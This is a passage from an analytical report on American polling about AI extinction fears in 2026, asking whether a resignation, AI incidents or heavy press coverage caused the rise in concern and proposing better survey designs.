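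The timing of the rise in prompted concern is even harder to establish. YouGov's spring poll ended on 2 April, and the September polls by Politico and Quinnipiac used different questions. Two polls five months apart also can't show whether concern rose slowly or suddenly. A rise of three points a month from April would have left concern 15 points higher by September, and so would a flat summer followed by a 15-point jump in the week of the resignation.

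### Why timing cannot identify the cause

Even if weekly polls had recorded a jump in concern after 7 September, they would not show what caused it, because several things happened at about the same time. On 3 September, two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. A person who became worried that week might have been responding to the resignation or to evidence that AI was improving quickly.

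The events also influenced one another. Marks cited the summer's incidents when supporting Coxon. Without them, his argument would have been more theoretical and reporters might have given it less space. Many people might never have heard of the incidents if not for the resignation. If the incidents and the resignation produced the rise together, it makes little sense to ask how much of it each one caused.

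The amount of coverage may have mattered more than its content. *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described intense worry in offices and at dinner tables by 12 September. Two days later, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) complained that the press was obsessed with doomsday and ignoring the failure of government regulators. If repetition alone makes a danger come to mind more easily, weeks of coverage could have raised concern even among people who found Coxon unconvincing.

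Political differences offer weak evidence that the national rise in concern came more from warnings than from incidents. YouGov found that concern that AI would end humanity had risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 but had hardly changed among conservatives. In Engagious' first round, warnings from executives also persuaded liberals but not conservatives, while the real incident seemed to persuade both. If incidents had caused most of the national rise, more conservatives should have become concerned.

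There are other explanations for the political gap. On 11 September, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction, which may have reassured some of his supporters. The gap may also have started to open before the summer's incidents. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which reported a survey from early 2026, found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. But in the Politico poll, according to Landymore, Trump's voters were as likely as Harris's to be almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity.

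The same poll is the best evidence of how people judged those giving the warnings. Twenty-six percent thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, while about half thought they believed what they said. People can distrust executives and still think they are sincere, which would explain why the Quinnipiac poll found low trust in executives alongside high concern about AI. But no one asked the same question before the resignation, so the answers do not show that the resignation made anyone less suspicious.

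A general turn against AI does not obviously explain the September figures. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But worry about the speed of development was widespread. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that figure from an AP-NORC poll on 8 October. People can be content with the AI they use now and still fear what companies will build next.

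Pollsters could learn more from the next warning or incident if they asked the same question every week and asked people what they had heard. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to read about an incident, some to read about a resignation and some to read neither, then question them all again a month later. The follow-up would also show whether those who became more worried had signed a petition, written to a representative or moved AI up their list of problems.
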